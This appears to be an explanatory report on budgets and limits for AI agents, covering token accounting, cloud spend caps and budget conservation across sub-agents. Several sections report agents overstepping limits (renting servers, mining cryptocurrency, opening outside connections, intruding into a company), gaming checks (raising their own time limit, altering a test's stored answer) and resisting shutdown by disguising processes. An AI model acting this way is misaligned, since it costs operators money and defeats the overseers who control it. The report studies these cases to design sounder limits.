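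Suppose, leaving aside input costs, that output costs $10 per million tokens, answers are limited to 1,000 tokens, and an agent has $0.02 left in its budget. The software reserves $0.01 for the answer and makes the call. The model uses 8,000 tokens on reasoning and 1,000 on the answer, so the provider bills $0.09. The agent has exceeded its budget by $0.07, even though the software checked the budget before the call and the answer stayed within its limit.

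For these models, Khan recommends limiting reasoning through the provider's settings and using reservation as a backup. Operators who try to allow for reasoning by reserving extra may misjudge the amount badly, and Khan reports that first estimates have been wrong by a factor of ten. The original calculation still holds where a provider's output limit includes reasoning tokens, so operators should check what the limit covers for each model.

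Even for ordinary models, the software usually relies on the provider to report how many tokens a call used. Khan cites bug reports of missing usage figures, and if the user cancels a reply partway through, the final figure may never arrive. A local meter can then record less usage than the provider bills for, even if no one has tampered with it.

### Long chains of small turns

Even an exact limit on each turn doesn't limit the total cost of a task. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software normally resends the task's history at every turn. That history includes the result of each tool call, which the model processes again on every later turn.

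If each turn adds k tokens to the history, the model reads k tokens on the first turn, 2k on the second and nk on turn n. The total over n turns is

k × n(n + 1) / 2.

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the last turn of a 50-turn task processes 50,000 tokens and the whole task processes 1,275,000. In a 100-turn task, the last turn processes 100,000 tokens and the whole task 5,050,000. Doubling the number of turns doubles the largest turn but roughly quadruples the total. Neither task would exceed a limit of 100,000 tokens per turn.

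A tool can lengthen the chain by returning its results in small pieces, so that the agent has to keep asking for more. Only a cumulative count can detect this, whether it results from poor design or a deliberate attempt to run up the agent's bill. Providers often charge less for text kept from an earlier turn, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

### The agent that scanned a hobby network

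DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise running the technologies behind the internet's backbone. On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked its members to register it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request, in which the agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide.

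The key gave the agent unrestricted use of the operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed to scan at 20 gigabits a second with capacity to spare. It rented five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and Lambda functions. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, and each run created another copy of everything. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the scan.

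A token budget would have done little to prevent this. Each server order takes only one short tool call, so the agent could rent a great deal of capacity while using few tokens. Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for agents, makes the same point about gateways that limit spending on models. Such a gateway counts calls to the model provider but not requests to AWS for more servers, so it would not have counted the servers in this case.

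After stopping the agent, the operator told DN42 that the next one would have a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The restricted key could have prevented the bill, but the speed limit alone would not have, because AWS charges for a large server no matter how slowly it scans.

### The accounting agent

The second case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill (2026) summarises it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial company had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent, which nobody had attacked, kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000.

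The accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute, too fast for someone checking the account once a day to catch. The two agents in Ye and Tan's story took eleven days to run up a similar bill, so a daily check could have allowed someone to stop them early. The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.30 each and came at more than four a second, so a $500 cap with a check before each call would have stopped it after about 150 calls, in well under a minute.

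Churchill argues that the agent should also have stopped and asked for help when the tool failed. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and its loop disrupted live transactions. A spending cap would have shortened the disruption but not prevented it, since even 150 attempts to alter a financial record may do damage. Churchill suggests that such an agent only propose corrections, for a person or a second check to apply.

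Even Amazon, which sells cloud computing and tools for controlling its cost, spent $1.8 million on a job using Anthropic's Claude that failed after going 860% over budget, according to *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026). If the 860% is the excess, the planned cost was about $190,000.

### What the agent tools count

The *Budget* page for Docker's tool for running agents describes three optional ceilings, on dollars, tokens and working time. No budget is set by default. When an agent crosses a ceiling, the run ends, and the software doesn't offer to continue. Agents that use the same named budget share a single allowance.

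Docker's software checks the ceilings between turns and won't interrupt a model call or tool that has already started, so the agent can exceed them by as much as one turn uses. Working time includes only the time the agent spends on its turns, so the budget doesn't run out while the user is away. A server the agent has rented therefore adds nothing to the count while the agent is idle, and ending the run doesn't shut the server down. The software keeps the counters only in memory, so restarting it resets them to zero even if the agent resumes the same conversation.

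The dollar ceiling counts only the use of models with a known price. A model running on the operator's own machine adds nothing to the total unless the operator assigns it a price. Docker chose to exclude unpriced use and show a warning because it had no accurate figure to add. Operators can still limit that use with the token ceiling, which doesn't depend on prices.

Snowflake, a data platform, lets operators set monthly budgets for its agents. The operator attaches a label to an agent, and Snowflake adds up the credits (its unit of billing) that the agent uses. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* explains that reaching the limit doesn't block anything by itself. To block use, the operator has to write a small program that withdraws access and have Snowflake run it at 100% of the budget. Even then, users who have access to agents through another role can keep using them.

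The action can also come up to eight hours after the agent passes the limit, or two hours with a faster option. At the accounting agent's rate, an agent would spend about $400,000 in eight hours. Snowflake advises customers to set an earlier threshold, such as 80%, but at that rate of spending the earlier warning would also come too late.

Snowflake also has an attribution problem. When a request starts in CoWork, another Snowflake product, and CoWork calls the agent, Snowflake charges the use to CoWork, so a budget that covers only the agent misses it. The Linux kernel similarly charged a container's logging to the logging service.

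| Tool | What it counts | When it acts | Use that it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | Dollars, tokens and working time in a session | At the end of a turn | Dollars for models without a listed price |
| Snowflake | Credits in a month | Up to eight hours late | Requests that start in CoWork |
| LiteLLM | Dollars spent on model calls | After the call returns | Servers and other services |
| Limits on rounds of work | Rounds | At the last permitted round | The cost of each round |

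### Spending caps at the cloud provider

The provider that sends the bill is better placed to limit it, since it can see use that never passes through the agent's software. For most of 2026, the usual tool at AWS was AWS Budgets, which compares a customer's spending with a figure the customer sets and can then send a warning or take an action. But InfoQ reports that AWS's billing figures can lag by up to 24 hours, so the action may come a day after the money is spent.

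InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to call Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which cost the agency $14,000 in a day. The agency had meant to use only a small, cheap model and expected to pay less than $100, but its keys worked for every model on offer.

AWS records each request for a server or a model call within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing figures, and an operator can set an alarm on these records. AWS can also refuse certain requests, such as orders for large servers from an account that an agent uses. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who publicised the agency's case, observed that restricting an agent to small servers limits the damage it can do. The DN42 agent multiplied its costs by repeating an order, so this restriction works only if the number of servers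 is also limited.

In September 2026 AWS introduced a monthly spend limit that pauses a project for the rest of the month. AWS at first offered it to only a limited number of customers (Willison, 2026, *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*). The limit applies to a project's total use, which suits an agent that might buy anything. How far spending can exceed the limit depends on how quickly AWS can add up that use. A limit based on day-old figures would not have stopped the DN42 agent or the thieves before most of the money was gone.

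Google Cloud had launched a similar feature in July, and InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) describes the version it released to all customers in the autumn. Each cap applies to one service within a project. When spending reaches the monthly amount, Google pauses new use of that service without deleting anything, and lifts the pause at the start of the next month. Google estimates current costs, which should let the cap act sooner than one that waits for the bill. The pause still takes effect after a delay, and the customer pays for whatever the project uses in the meantime, so the bill can exceed the cap.

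Google's caps cover four services: the Gemini API, which gives access to Google's models; its Agent Platform; and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' programs. They don't cover ordinary virtual machines, so an agent on Google Cloud that behaved like the one on DN42 could have reached its cap for model calls and left large servers running. To prevent this, the operator would have had to deny the agent permission to rent them.

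### Should a hard cap be the default?

Willison wants every service that charges by use to have a hard spending cap by default, which customers can remove by ticking a clearly worded box. A warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep when it arrives. Coding agents make unexpected bills more common because they let people with little experience deploy programs that rent storage and computing, often without knowing what could make the cost rise.

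The usual objection to spending caps is that a business doesn't want its website to go down because it has exceeded a budget, perhaps on its busiest day of the year. Willison answers that most businesses would prefer some errors to an unexpected bill of $10,000 or more. That seems right for an experiment or a small site, but less so for a large shop that takes $10,000 every few minutes. Such a shop can change the default, but a beginner may not know the setting exists, so the default matters most for beginners.

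The objection is much weaker for agents if the operator keeps them separate from services that customers depend on. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent's work. A cap on that account then interrupts only that agent. An agent that runs part of a live service is harder to stop safely, so its operator needs a plan for when it reaches the cap, such as handing its work to a person.

A hard cap also makes metering errors more serious. On July 17, 2026, a fault at AWS showed customers enormous charges that they didn't owe. *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026) describes a customer whose only resource was a storage area untouched since 2023. With only alerts in place, the error frightened the customer, but a hard cap relying on the same false figures would have cut off working services across many accounts at once. This is a good reason for a cap to pause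 services without deleting anything, as Google's does, and to give customers a quick way to lift the pause.

### Money as a catch-all measure

A spending limit covers more than any other single measure because it applies to anything the agent can buy. A limit on the DN42 operator's AWS account would have counted load balancers along with servers, at prices AWS keeps up to date, whether or not the operator foresaw them. Money resembles Ethereum's gas in this respect, but the provider sets its prices to run a business rather than to reflect the load on a machine.

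Spending is an imperfect measure of use even when every charge is correct. AWS agreed to reduce the DN42 bill from $6,531.30 to $1,894, a cut of 71%, although the agent's server use was the same. Prices also fall over time, so a fixed budget gradually allows an agent to do more. For example, $5 buys 500,000 tokens at $10 per million and 5 million tokens at $1 per million.

The larger weakness is that a payer's budget counts only what that payer is billed for. Computing on the operator's own hardware adds nothing to the bill, nor does work within a free allowance or a flat monthly plan. The PurpleUrchin miners opened more accounts to get more free allowances, and Mandiant reports that criminals now register accounts automatically to get around the billing limits of AI services.

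An agent's usage can also be billed to someone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a trade in stolen access to AI models that has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. If an agent found a stolen access key and used it, none of that work would be charged to its own budget. Lowering the agent's spending limit would only make the key more useful to it, so the operator has to control which keys and services the agent can reach.

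Some of the harm an agent causes never appears as a charge for computing. If the DN42 scan had run at 20 gigabits a second, the traffic would have reached hobbyists' small servers, and their owners would have had to deal with it. The accounting agent's $50,000 bill also left out the transactions the agent disrupted.

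## Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Many agents can start other agents and hand them part of a task. If a limit applies to each agent separately, every sub-agent brings a new allowance with it. Suppose each agent may use 100,000 tokens and start five others. The first agent and its five sub-agents can use 600,000 tokens between them. If each sub-agent then starts five more, there are 31 agents with 3.1 million tokens. With a limit of b per agent, k sub-agents for each agent and d levels of delegation, the total is

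b × (1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ),

which has no bound unless something restricts both k and d.

The PurpleUrchin miners multiplied their free allowances in a similar way, but they needed false identities, whereas an agent can just start sub-agents, an ordinary feature of its software. The remedy is budget conservation, the rule that an agent and all its sub-agents together cannot consume more than the original grant. Designers had versions of this rule decades before language models. The rule is much harder to enforce when sub-agents work at the same time, or on computers that can lose contact with each other.

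### Permits and meters

In the 1990s, the company General Magic developed Telescript, a system for mobile agents, which were programs that moved between computers while running, for example to shop for their users. They ran unattended on other people's machines, so each carried a permit. According to *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996), a permit could limit an agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its amount of computation, known as its allowance. An agent that created others had to share its allowance with them and could not give them any ability it lacked. A message in *Info on Telescript* (Johnson, 1994) called secure permits crucial, because agents might otherwise clone themselves until the system crashed. It also described agents paying "Teleclicks" for access to resources, spending that a permit could limit.

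Telescript destroyed any agent that exceeded one of these amounts. An agent could protect itself by setting a lower, temporary limit, and exceeding that limit produced only a notification. White's sample shopping agent allowed itself 90% of its time and computation for the trip and kept 10% to get home. A modern agent needs a similar reserve if it has to save its work or shut down rented servers before it stops.

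KeyKOS, an operating system that ran commercial services from 1983, enforced conservation differently. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, lists three main requirements for the system, whose development began in 1975. One was more accurate accounting than any then available. Every program needed a meter, which held an amount of processor time and counted down as the program ran. A program could create meters below its own and give them to other programs. Hardy's *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985) explains that each use of the processor counted against the program's own meter and every meter above it. The allowances lower in the tree could therefore add up to more than the parent's, as in Linux control groups, because the parent's meter still limited their combined use.

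When a meter reached zero, the program stopped without losing its work. KeyKOS then called another program, the meter keeper, which could add more time. Meters covered only processor time, according to Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues in *Security in KeyKOS*. Storage came from space banks, which also formed a tree. A department that bought a megabyte received a bank of 256 pages, each of 4 kilobytes, and could create smaller banks inside it with their own limits.

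### Allocating budgets before the work starts

Ye and Tan apply conservation to AI agents. An agent that delegates work gives each sub-agent a contract, which sets out its job and its own list of ceilings. For every measure, the sub-agents' ceilings must add up to no more than the parent's:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

A sub-agent can delegate again under the same rule, so adding levels doesn't increase the total. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected costs. The parent can divide the rest equally, by the expected difficulty of each job, or according to what the sub-agents request. Any unused budget returns to a common pool.

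For example, a parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in a pool and give its three sub-agents 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first finishes after using 25,000, its unused 20,000 go into the pool, which then holds 30,000.

Only one of the paper's four experiments tested this kind of delegation. Three agents worked in turn on each of 50 research topics, and their ceilings never added up to more than the total budget. A check during allocation should guarantee that, but it doesn't keep each agent within its share. The monitor checks only between actions, and in one trial an agent with a ceiling of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before it was stopped. An overshoot of 16,000 tokens would exceed the 10,000 that the parent kept back in the example above.

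The other experiments tested contracts without divided budgets. On 70 programming problems, agents with a token budget and at most three rounds of work used 3,461 tokens on average, compared with 34,606 for agents with no token budget and up to six rounds. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of rounds also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction in tokens came from the budget. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23%. On 50 logic puzzles, the success rate rose from 70% under the strictest contract to 86% under the most generous. These are small tests on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and they provide little evidence about rare failures or large groups of agents.

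If the whole plan is known in advance, software can check the division before any agent starts. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system that does this for six measures: rounds of work, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. For each agent in the plan, the system adds the agent's own use to its sub-agents' budgets. It rejects the plan if any total is higher than that agent's ceiling.

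In the paper's example, the coordinating agent has 30 rounds, 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens. Together, its three sub-agents receive all the rounds and tool calls, but only 160,000 tokens. Under the paper's rule, the coordinator then can't take any rounds itself, even though it has 340,000 tokens left. A parent agent therefore has to reserve some of every resource it needs for its own work.

The check assumes that every tool call uses a fixed and known amount of resources. If that amount varies at random, Talluri and colleagues can guarantee only that expected use stays within the budget. They tested the system on a simplified stand-in for real coding tasks. The check also runs before the work starts, so it can't detect mistakes in counting what the agents later use.

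### Three sub-agents and one counter

Separate shares can leave one sub-agent with unused budget while another runs out. The sub-agents could draw on one shared counter instead, but this is safe only if each of them checks the balance and reserves its share in a single step. Khan's *Token Budgets* includes a test of what happens when they don't, in which three sub-agents each made one model call at the same time. A call normally cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software estimated the maximum at 31 thousandths.

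In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the shared counter, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 against a cap of 60. Khan compared this with four versions that reserved money or divided it beforehand.

| How the sub-agents got their money | Cap | Sub-agents that ran | Amount spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
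| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve 31. This left 29, too little for a second reservation. If another sub-agent had tried again after the first call finished, it would have found 37 and could have run. (The Rust version with a lock spent only 1 because its prompt was much shorter.)

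Dividing a cap of 60 among three sub-agents gave each one 20. Each had to reserve 31 to run, so none of them could, although the same money would have paid for two calls. With a cap of 100, each sub-agent got 33 and all three ran.

The model's settings made its answers nearly identical each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one result repeated than to 30 separate results. They show that the error can occur, but not how common it is. Khan also found that the faulty counter stayed within any cap large enough to cover all three calls, so a developer who tested it only with a generous budget would not notice the fault.

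Khan's own tool is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can prevent a program from copying a value. If a developer tries to give the same budget to two sub-agents, or to spend from a budget after dividing it, the program won't compile. A correct lock limits spending just as well, but the developer has to remember to use it everywhere the budget is accessed.

### Two authorised payments, three made

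A lock helps less when sub-agents run on different computers, because messages between them can go missing. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which lost messages cause a correctly divided budget to fail. A user authorises two payments, and a coordinating agent allocates one to each of two workers, A and B.

| Event | Payments the ledger still allows | Payments made |
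|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 |
| B makes a payment | 1 | 1 |
| A requests a payment, but the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 |
| The controller stops waiting and refunds A's unit | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the refunded unit | 0 | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through | 0 | 3 |

Waiting longer would not make the refund safe. However long the controller goes without a reply, the payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded and the reply is late.

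Zhu and Wang's repair builds on reservation. The maximum cost stays charged until there is proof of what happened to a request. All requests pass through a gateway, which keeps its own record of them. If the gateway returns a signed receipt for a completed payment, the software charges the actual cost and releases the rest. If the gateway proves that it never accepted the request and never will, the software releases the whole amount. Without either proof, an administrator can write the money off but can't spend it again.

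In the example, A's unit would have stayed charged and the software would have refused B's second payment, so the total could not have gone above two.

A delayed request might still reach the gateway after a refund, so the gateway has to start rejecting further requests made under A's old allocation before it certifies that a payment didn't happen. The gateway doesn't cancel requests it has already accepted, so their cost stays charged. Every request carries a fixed identifier so that the gateway can recognise repeats and avoid paying twice.

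The software records the charge before it sends the request. A crash between the two steps can tie up money for a payment that never happened, but if the order were reversed, a crash could leave a payment that the budget never counted.

### Keeping the ledger true to events

Zhu and Wang prove two conservation laws for this design. Ledger conservation means that every unit of the budget is always in exactly one place:

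available + in transit + reserved + awaiting an outcome + spent + written off = issued.

Effect conservation connects the ledger to what the agents did. Every action must have its own charge. The resources used by settled actions, plus the maximum that actions still uncertain or written off could have used, must not exceed the grant.

Suppose an agent has a grant of $100. It has completed one action for $22 and is waiting to learn the outcome of another that could cost up to $40. The ledger shows $22 spent, $40 awaiting an outcome and the remaining $38 available. Total spending so far is at most $62.

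The faulty system in the payment example satisfied the first law throughout. At the end, its ledger showed two units issued and two spent, both by B. It broke the second law because A's payment no longer had a charge. A meter that reports too low a price can cause the same problem, since the ledger may balance while the real cost is higher than the amount charged.

The laws apply separately to each measure. A budget could limit dollars, paid calls, messages to a particular recipient and changes to a live system, and an agent could not exchange one for another unless someone had authorised the exchange. A separate limit on changes to financial records would have restricted the damage the accounting agent did, even if its calls had been free.

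Extra budget can also appear when branches of work merge. Suppose two sub-agents each report ten calls remaining, but these are the same ten calls. A third agent that combines their results must not assume it has twenty. In Zhu and Wang's design, that agent gains budget only when the software moves specific units to it and confirms that no unit appears twice.

### Why disconnected branches need their own shares

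KeyKOS could update a whole chain of meters because one kernel monitored everything the machine did. Agents on different computers can lose their connection, and Zhu and Wang prove that when this happens, they can't safely draw on a shared balance without giving something up.

Suppose the budget allows one more paid action, nobody has assigned it to either of two branches, and the branches lose contact. Both have a record that one action is left. If only one branch receives a request, a system that must keep working during the disconnection has to let that branch go ahead, whichever it is. If both receive requests, each has the same information as if the other had received nothing, so both go ahead and the system takes two paid actions when the budget allowed one.

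The system can avoid this by assigning the unit to one branch in advance, but then the other branch has to refuse even if the first never uses the unit. Or both can wait until they are back in contact. Better software can't remove this choice, because neither branch has the information it would need.

Separate shares can leave much of the budget unused. If a coordinator gives ten workers ten calls each and then loses contact with them, a worker that needs twelve has to stop, even if the other nine have 90 unused calls between them. Smaller initial shares with top-ups waste less but require more contact. An operator can choose between these based on how reliable the connections are and how much harm an extra action would do, since an extra bank transfer might matter much more than an extra web search.

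Calls with uncertain outcomes also tie up budget. Suppose an agent reserves $1 for each of 100 calls that cost $0.20 each. If five calls never produce a receipt, their $5 stays reserved, while the other 95 cost $19 in total. A faulty or hostile service that never confirmed any calls could make the whole budget unusable without causing any overspending.

### What the guarantee depends on

Zhu and Wang list nine assumptions, including that nobody can forge a budget, completed ledger entries survive a crash, and the gateway's receipts are accurate. The gateway must also enforce the maximum cost of each action. The guarantee doesn't hold if a provider can bill more than the software reserved, as some do for reasoning tokens. If the only evidence of cost is the agent's own report, the ledger can't be used to verify what the agent spent, though it may be internally consistent.

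The most demanding assumption, as in *Bounded Autonomy*, is that every action the budget covers passes through the gateway. Sub-agents create more ways for this assumption to fail. If even one sub-agent has its own key to the payment service, it can make payments that the ledger doesn't record, and the whole group can then exceed its limit.

The laws are proved for an abstract model, so anyone who builds such a system still has to show that each part behaves as the model requires. Zhu and Wang checked small cases exhaustively by computer and deliberately crashed a two-process prototype at different points. The prototype stayed within its budget through crashes, repeated messages, lost connections and late completions. They did not test it with commercial AI models or in a working business, where an old script or a forgotten access key might provide a way around the gateway.

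## Two research agents that used resources beyond their task

A budget can't contain an agent that can change its own limits. In 2024, developers reported that a research agent had tried to give itself more time. In a case published in December 2025, an agent used processors set aside for its training to do work nobody had assigned.

### The AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a system from Sakana AI and two universities that automates machine learning research. Language models propose an idea, edit a small program to test it, run the experiments and write a paper, for less than $15 per paper. The developers report three ways the system used more resources than they intended.

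| What happened | Measure | Limit | Was the limit within the agent's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments ran too long, and the agent edited code to allow more time | Running time | Two hours for each run | Possibly |
| A script kept relaunching itself | Number of processes | None reported | There was none to change |
| The agent saved a copy of the model after every update | Storage | None reported | There was none to change |

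The two-hour figure comes from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. Two of the AI Scientist's developers co-wrote it and add that the agent raised the limit from two hours to four.

The time limit at least showed that the experiments were overrunning, but nothing similar tracked the number of processes or the storage used. Someone had to stop the relaunching script by hand, although a process limit would have contained it. The saved copies took up nearly a terabyte.

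The time limit could not have prevented the storage problem, because a program that writes 140 megabytes a second can fill about a terabyte in two hours without exceeding the limit. A spending cap probably would not have prevented it either, because most of the cost of a paper came from calls to language models.

It isn't clear whether the agent could change its time limit. In the code that Sakana released, a separate program starts each experiment and stops it after 7,200 seconds (two hours). The agent edits only the experiment's own file, so changing a number there would not have extended the run past that limit. But the edit that Sakana published seems to come from an earlier version, which may have kept its only limit in a file the agent could edit.

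The two papers also differ on how well the agent was contained. Dharna and colleagues quote the developers as saying that it ran in a controlled sandbox, an enclosed environment for running code that might cause damage, but the 2024 paper says the system had "minimal direct sandboxing". The 2024 description fits better with a script that somebody had to stop by hand.

Even a secure two-hour limit would have been loose, because it applied to each run. The system could carry out five rounds of experiments and retry each failed run up to four times. If every run used its full two hours, a single paper could take 50 hours of computing.

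Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container, restricting its internet access and limiting its storage. They also saw some benefit in the lack of restrictions. When they forgot to create a results folder for one set of experiments, the agent noticed and fixed this in every successful run. A storage limit would not have prevented the fix, since an empty folder takes up almost no space.

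### ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an open-source agent model from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trains the model by having agents attempt huge numbers of tasks in sandboxes and using the results. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

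The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

According to the paper, the agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors (GPUs) provided for training. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access to the server. Neither was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The mining was discovered through network traffic, and the paper doesn't say how much computing it used or mention any compute limit that the agent exceeded.

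### Why a total can't show what the work was for

A quota on GPU time would not necessarily have detected the mining. Let a be the GPU-hours spent on assigned work, m the GPU-hours spent on anything else and b the quota. The meter checks only whether

a + m ≤ b.

Suppose the quota is 80 GPU-hours. One agent uses all 80 on its task, and another uses 60 on its task and 20 on mining. The meter shows 80 for both, which is within the limit. Lowering the quota to 60 reduces how much the second agent can mine, but the meter still doesn't show how that agent divides its hours between the task and mining.

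An operator could instead estimate how much computing the finished work should have needed and look for an excess. This works when the amount is predictable. In the system that trained ROME, demand for GPUs rises sharply when a new batch of attempts begins and falls once only a few slow ones remain. The software also keeps moving GPUs between running the attempts and updating the model. 20 missing GPU-hours could be hard to notice amid these changes. Mining on otherwise idle processors might not delay the training, and would make the machines look better used.

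Separate quotas for each job help narrow the search, because unexpected use then shows up under a particular job. The meter still has the same weakness within that job.

The network was a better place to look because mining earns money only if the miner can communicate with other computers. An operator who blocks connections to unapproved addresses therefore makes mining useless, even if GPU time is unlimited. This would not stop unassigned work that stays on the machine, such as an agent training its own model.

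### Pursuit of resources, side effect or bug

The agents may have acted this way because they were pursuing resources. Yudkowsky had warned years earlier that extra material and mental power helps with almost any goal, and more time for an experiment is a small example. Sakana AI said its agent sometimes did unexpected things to increase its chance of success, such as modifying and launching its own script.

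The design of the AI Scientist suggests a simpler explanation. When a run timed out, the software sent the error to a coding assistant to fix. Raising the limit is a common but lazy way to fix a timeout, and the published description doesn't show that anyone had told the assistant not to. The relaunching script may have come from a misunderstanding. According to the system's instructions, a certain command would run after each change, and the assistant seems to have taken this to mean that its own code had to run it. Saving the model after every update had no obvious benefit and seems to have been wasteful.

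Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* concedes that it is "not literally false" to say an AI scientist edited its own code to remove its limitations, but argues that nobody should be excited by it. Dharna and colleagues report the developers' view that such attempts are easy to spot and patch for now, but that a more devious agent might be harder to oversee. Both can be right, because the evidence that the agent deliberately pursued resources is weak in this case, but a badly placed limit would fail just as easily against a deliberate attempt.

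ROME's mining is harder to explain as a shortcut, because it did nothing for the assigned tasks. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The phrase leaves unclear whether the mining served a goal, as "instrumental" suggests, or was unintended, as "side effect" suggests. If the reward depended only on task success, training would not have discouraged mining that left the result unchanged. That would explain why the mining could persist, but not how it began.

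A system can learn to misuse a resource without anything like a desire for it. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller trained by reinforcement learning to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable. It succeeded by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The training did not account for this strain, which human engineers would have avoided without being told. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils.

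Readers have also questioned whether ROME was the model responsible. The paper describes the incident in its section on training data, and other models, including Claude and a larger Chinese model, generated some of that data. But the same passage refers to reinforcement learning, which suggests that ROME was responsible.

A later statement on X, which readers attributed to Alibaba, gave a milder account. It said a model investigating unusual processor use on a server had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process, and that everything had stayed inside an isolated sandbox. By this account, the mining was a misguided attempt at an assigned task. But the paper describes repeated violations that went beyond the sandbox, and the statement doesn't explain the outside connection or the attempts to reach internal systems.

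Some readers suspected an employee or an outside attacker instead. The match between the alerts and the agent's logs is fairly good evidence against that, although the paper doesn't reproduce the logs. The cause of the mining remains uncertain.

The difference between wasteful and deliberate resource use matters most to an operator after a limit takes effect. A storage cap stops both equally well, but a wasteful script then fails, while an agent seeking storage may look for it elsewhere.

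### Similar behaviour in 2026

More recent models provide clearer evidence that misunderstanding isn't always the explanation. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware these actions are transgressive when it takes them.

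Anthropic also described a case in which several Mythos 5 agents competed for resources while solving mathematics problems. A fault in the setup made some of them share a folder and a rate limit on outside calls. Many of the agents shut down others that shared their resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, sometimes by disguising their processes.

When agents share a limit, each has a reason to want the others to use less, as the cloud customers in *Resource-Freeing Attacks* did. The agents could have stayed within the limit on calls the whole time, and a meter of total calls would not have shown that they were stopping one another. Giving each agent its own allowance removes much of this incentive, and agents can also be denied permission to stop one another's processes.

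In another serious incident, OpenAI's models intruded into an outside company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the intrusion.

### Keeping limits and meters out of the agent's reach

An operator doesn't need to answer these questions about motive before moving the limits somewhere the agent can't edit them. That includes the number that sets the ceiling, the count of what the agent has used, and the program that compares the two. If the agent can edit any of these, it can disable the limit, intentionally or not.

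Keeping an agent's resource limits in a separate file may not be enough to protect them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch has a language model write programs, then automatically scores them against a correct answer. According to one of its developers, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, FunSearch found where the computer's memory stored that answer and changed it to make the test easier to pass. A count of processor time kept in the same memory would have been just as exposed.

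Later research agents separate the two more carefully. *ScienceClaw* (2026) describes a system that runs the agent's code in a separate process with its own folder and a time limit, and records the tokens and time used in each phase. Recording only tokens and time would still not have detected the terabyte of files the AI Scientist saved. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) also monitors storage and sets a hard limit on it.

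*Closing the empirical loop* also allows for experiments that need more time. The coding agent sets its own time limit, up to a fixed maximum. An agent that raised its limit from two hours to four under a maximum of three would get three. The agent can therefore adjust its limit as part of its ordinary work, and the operator still knows the longest a run can last.

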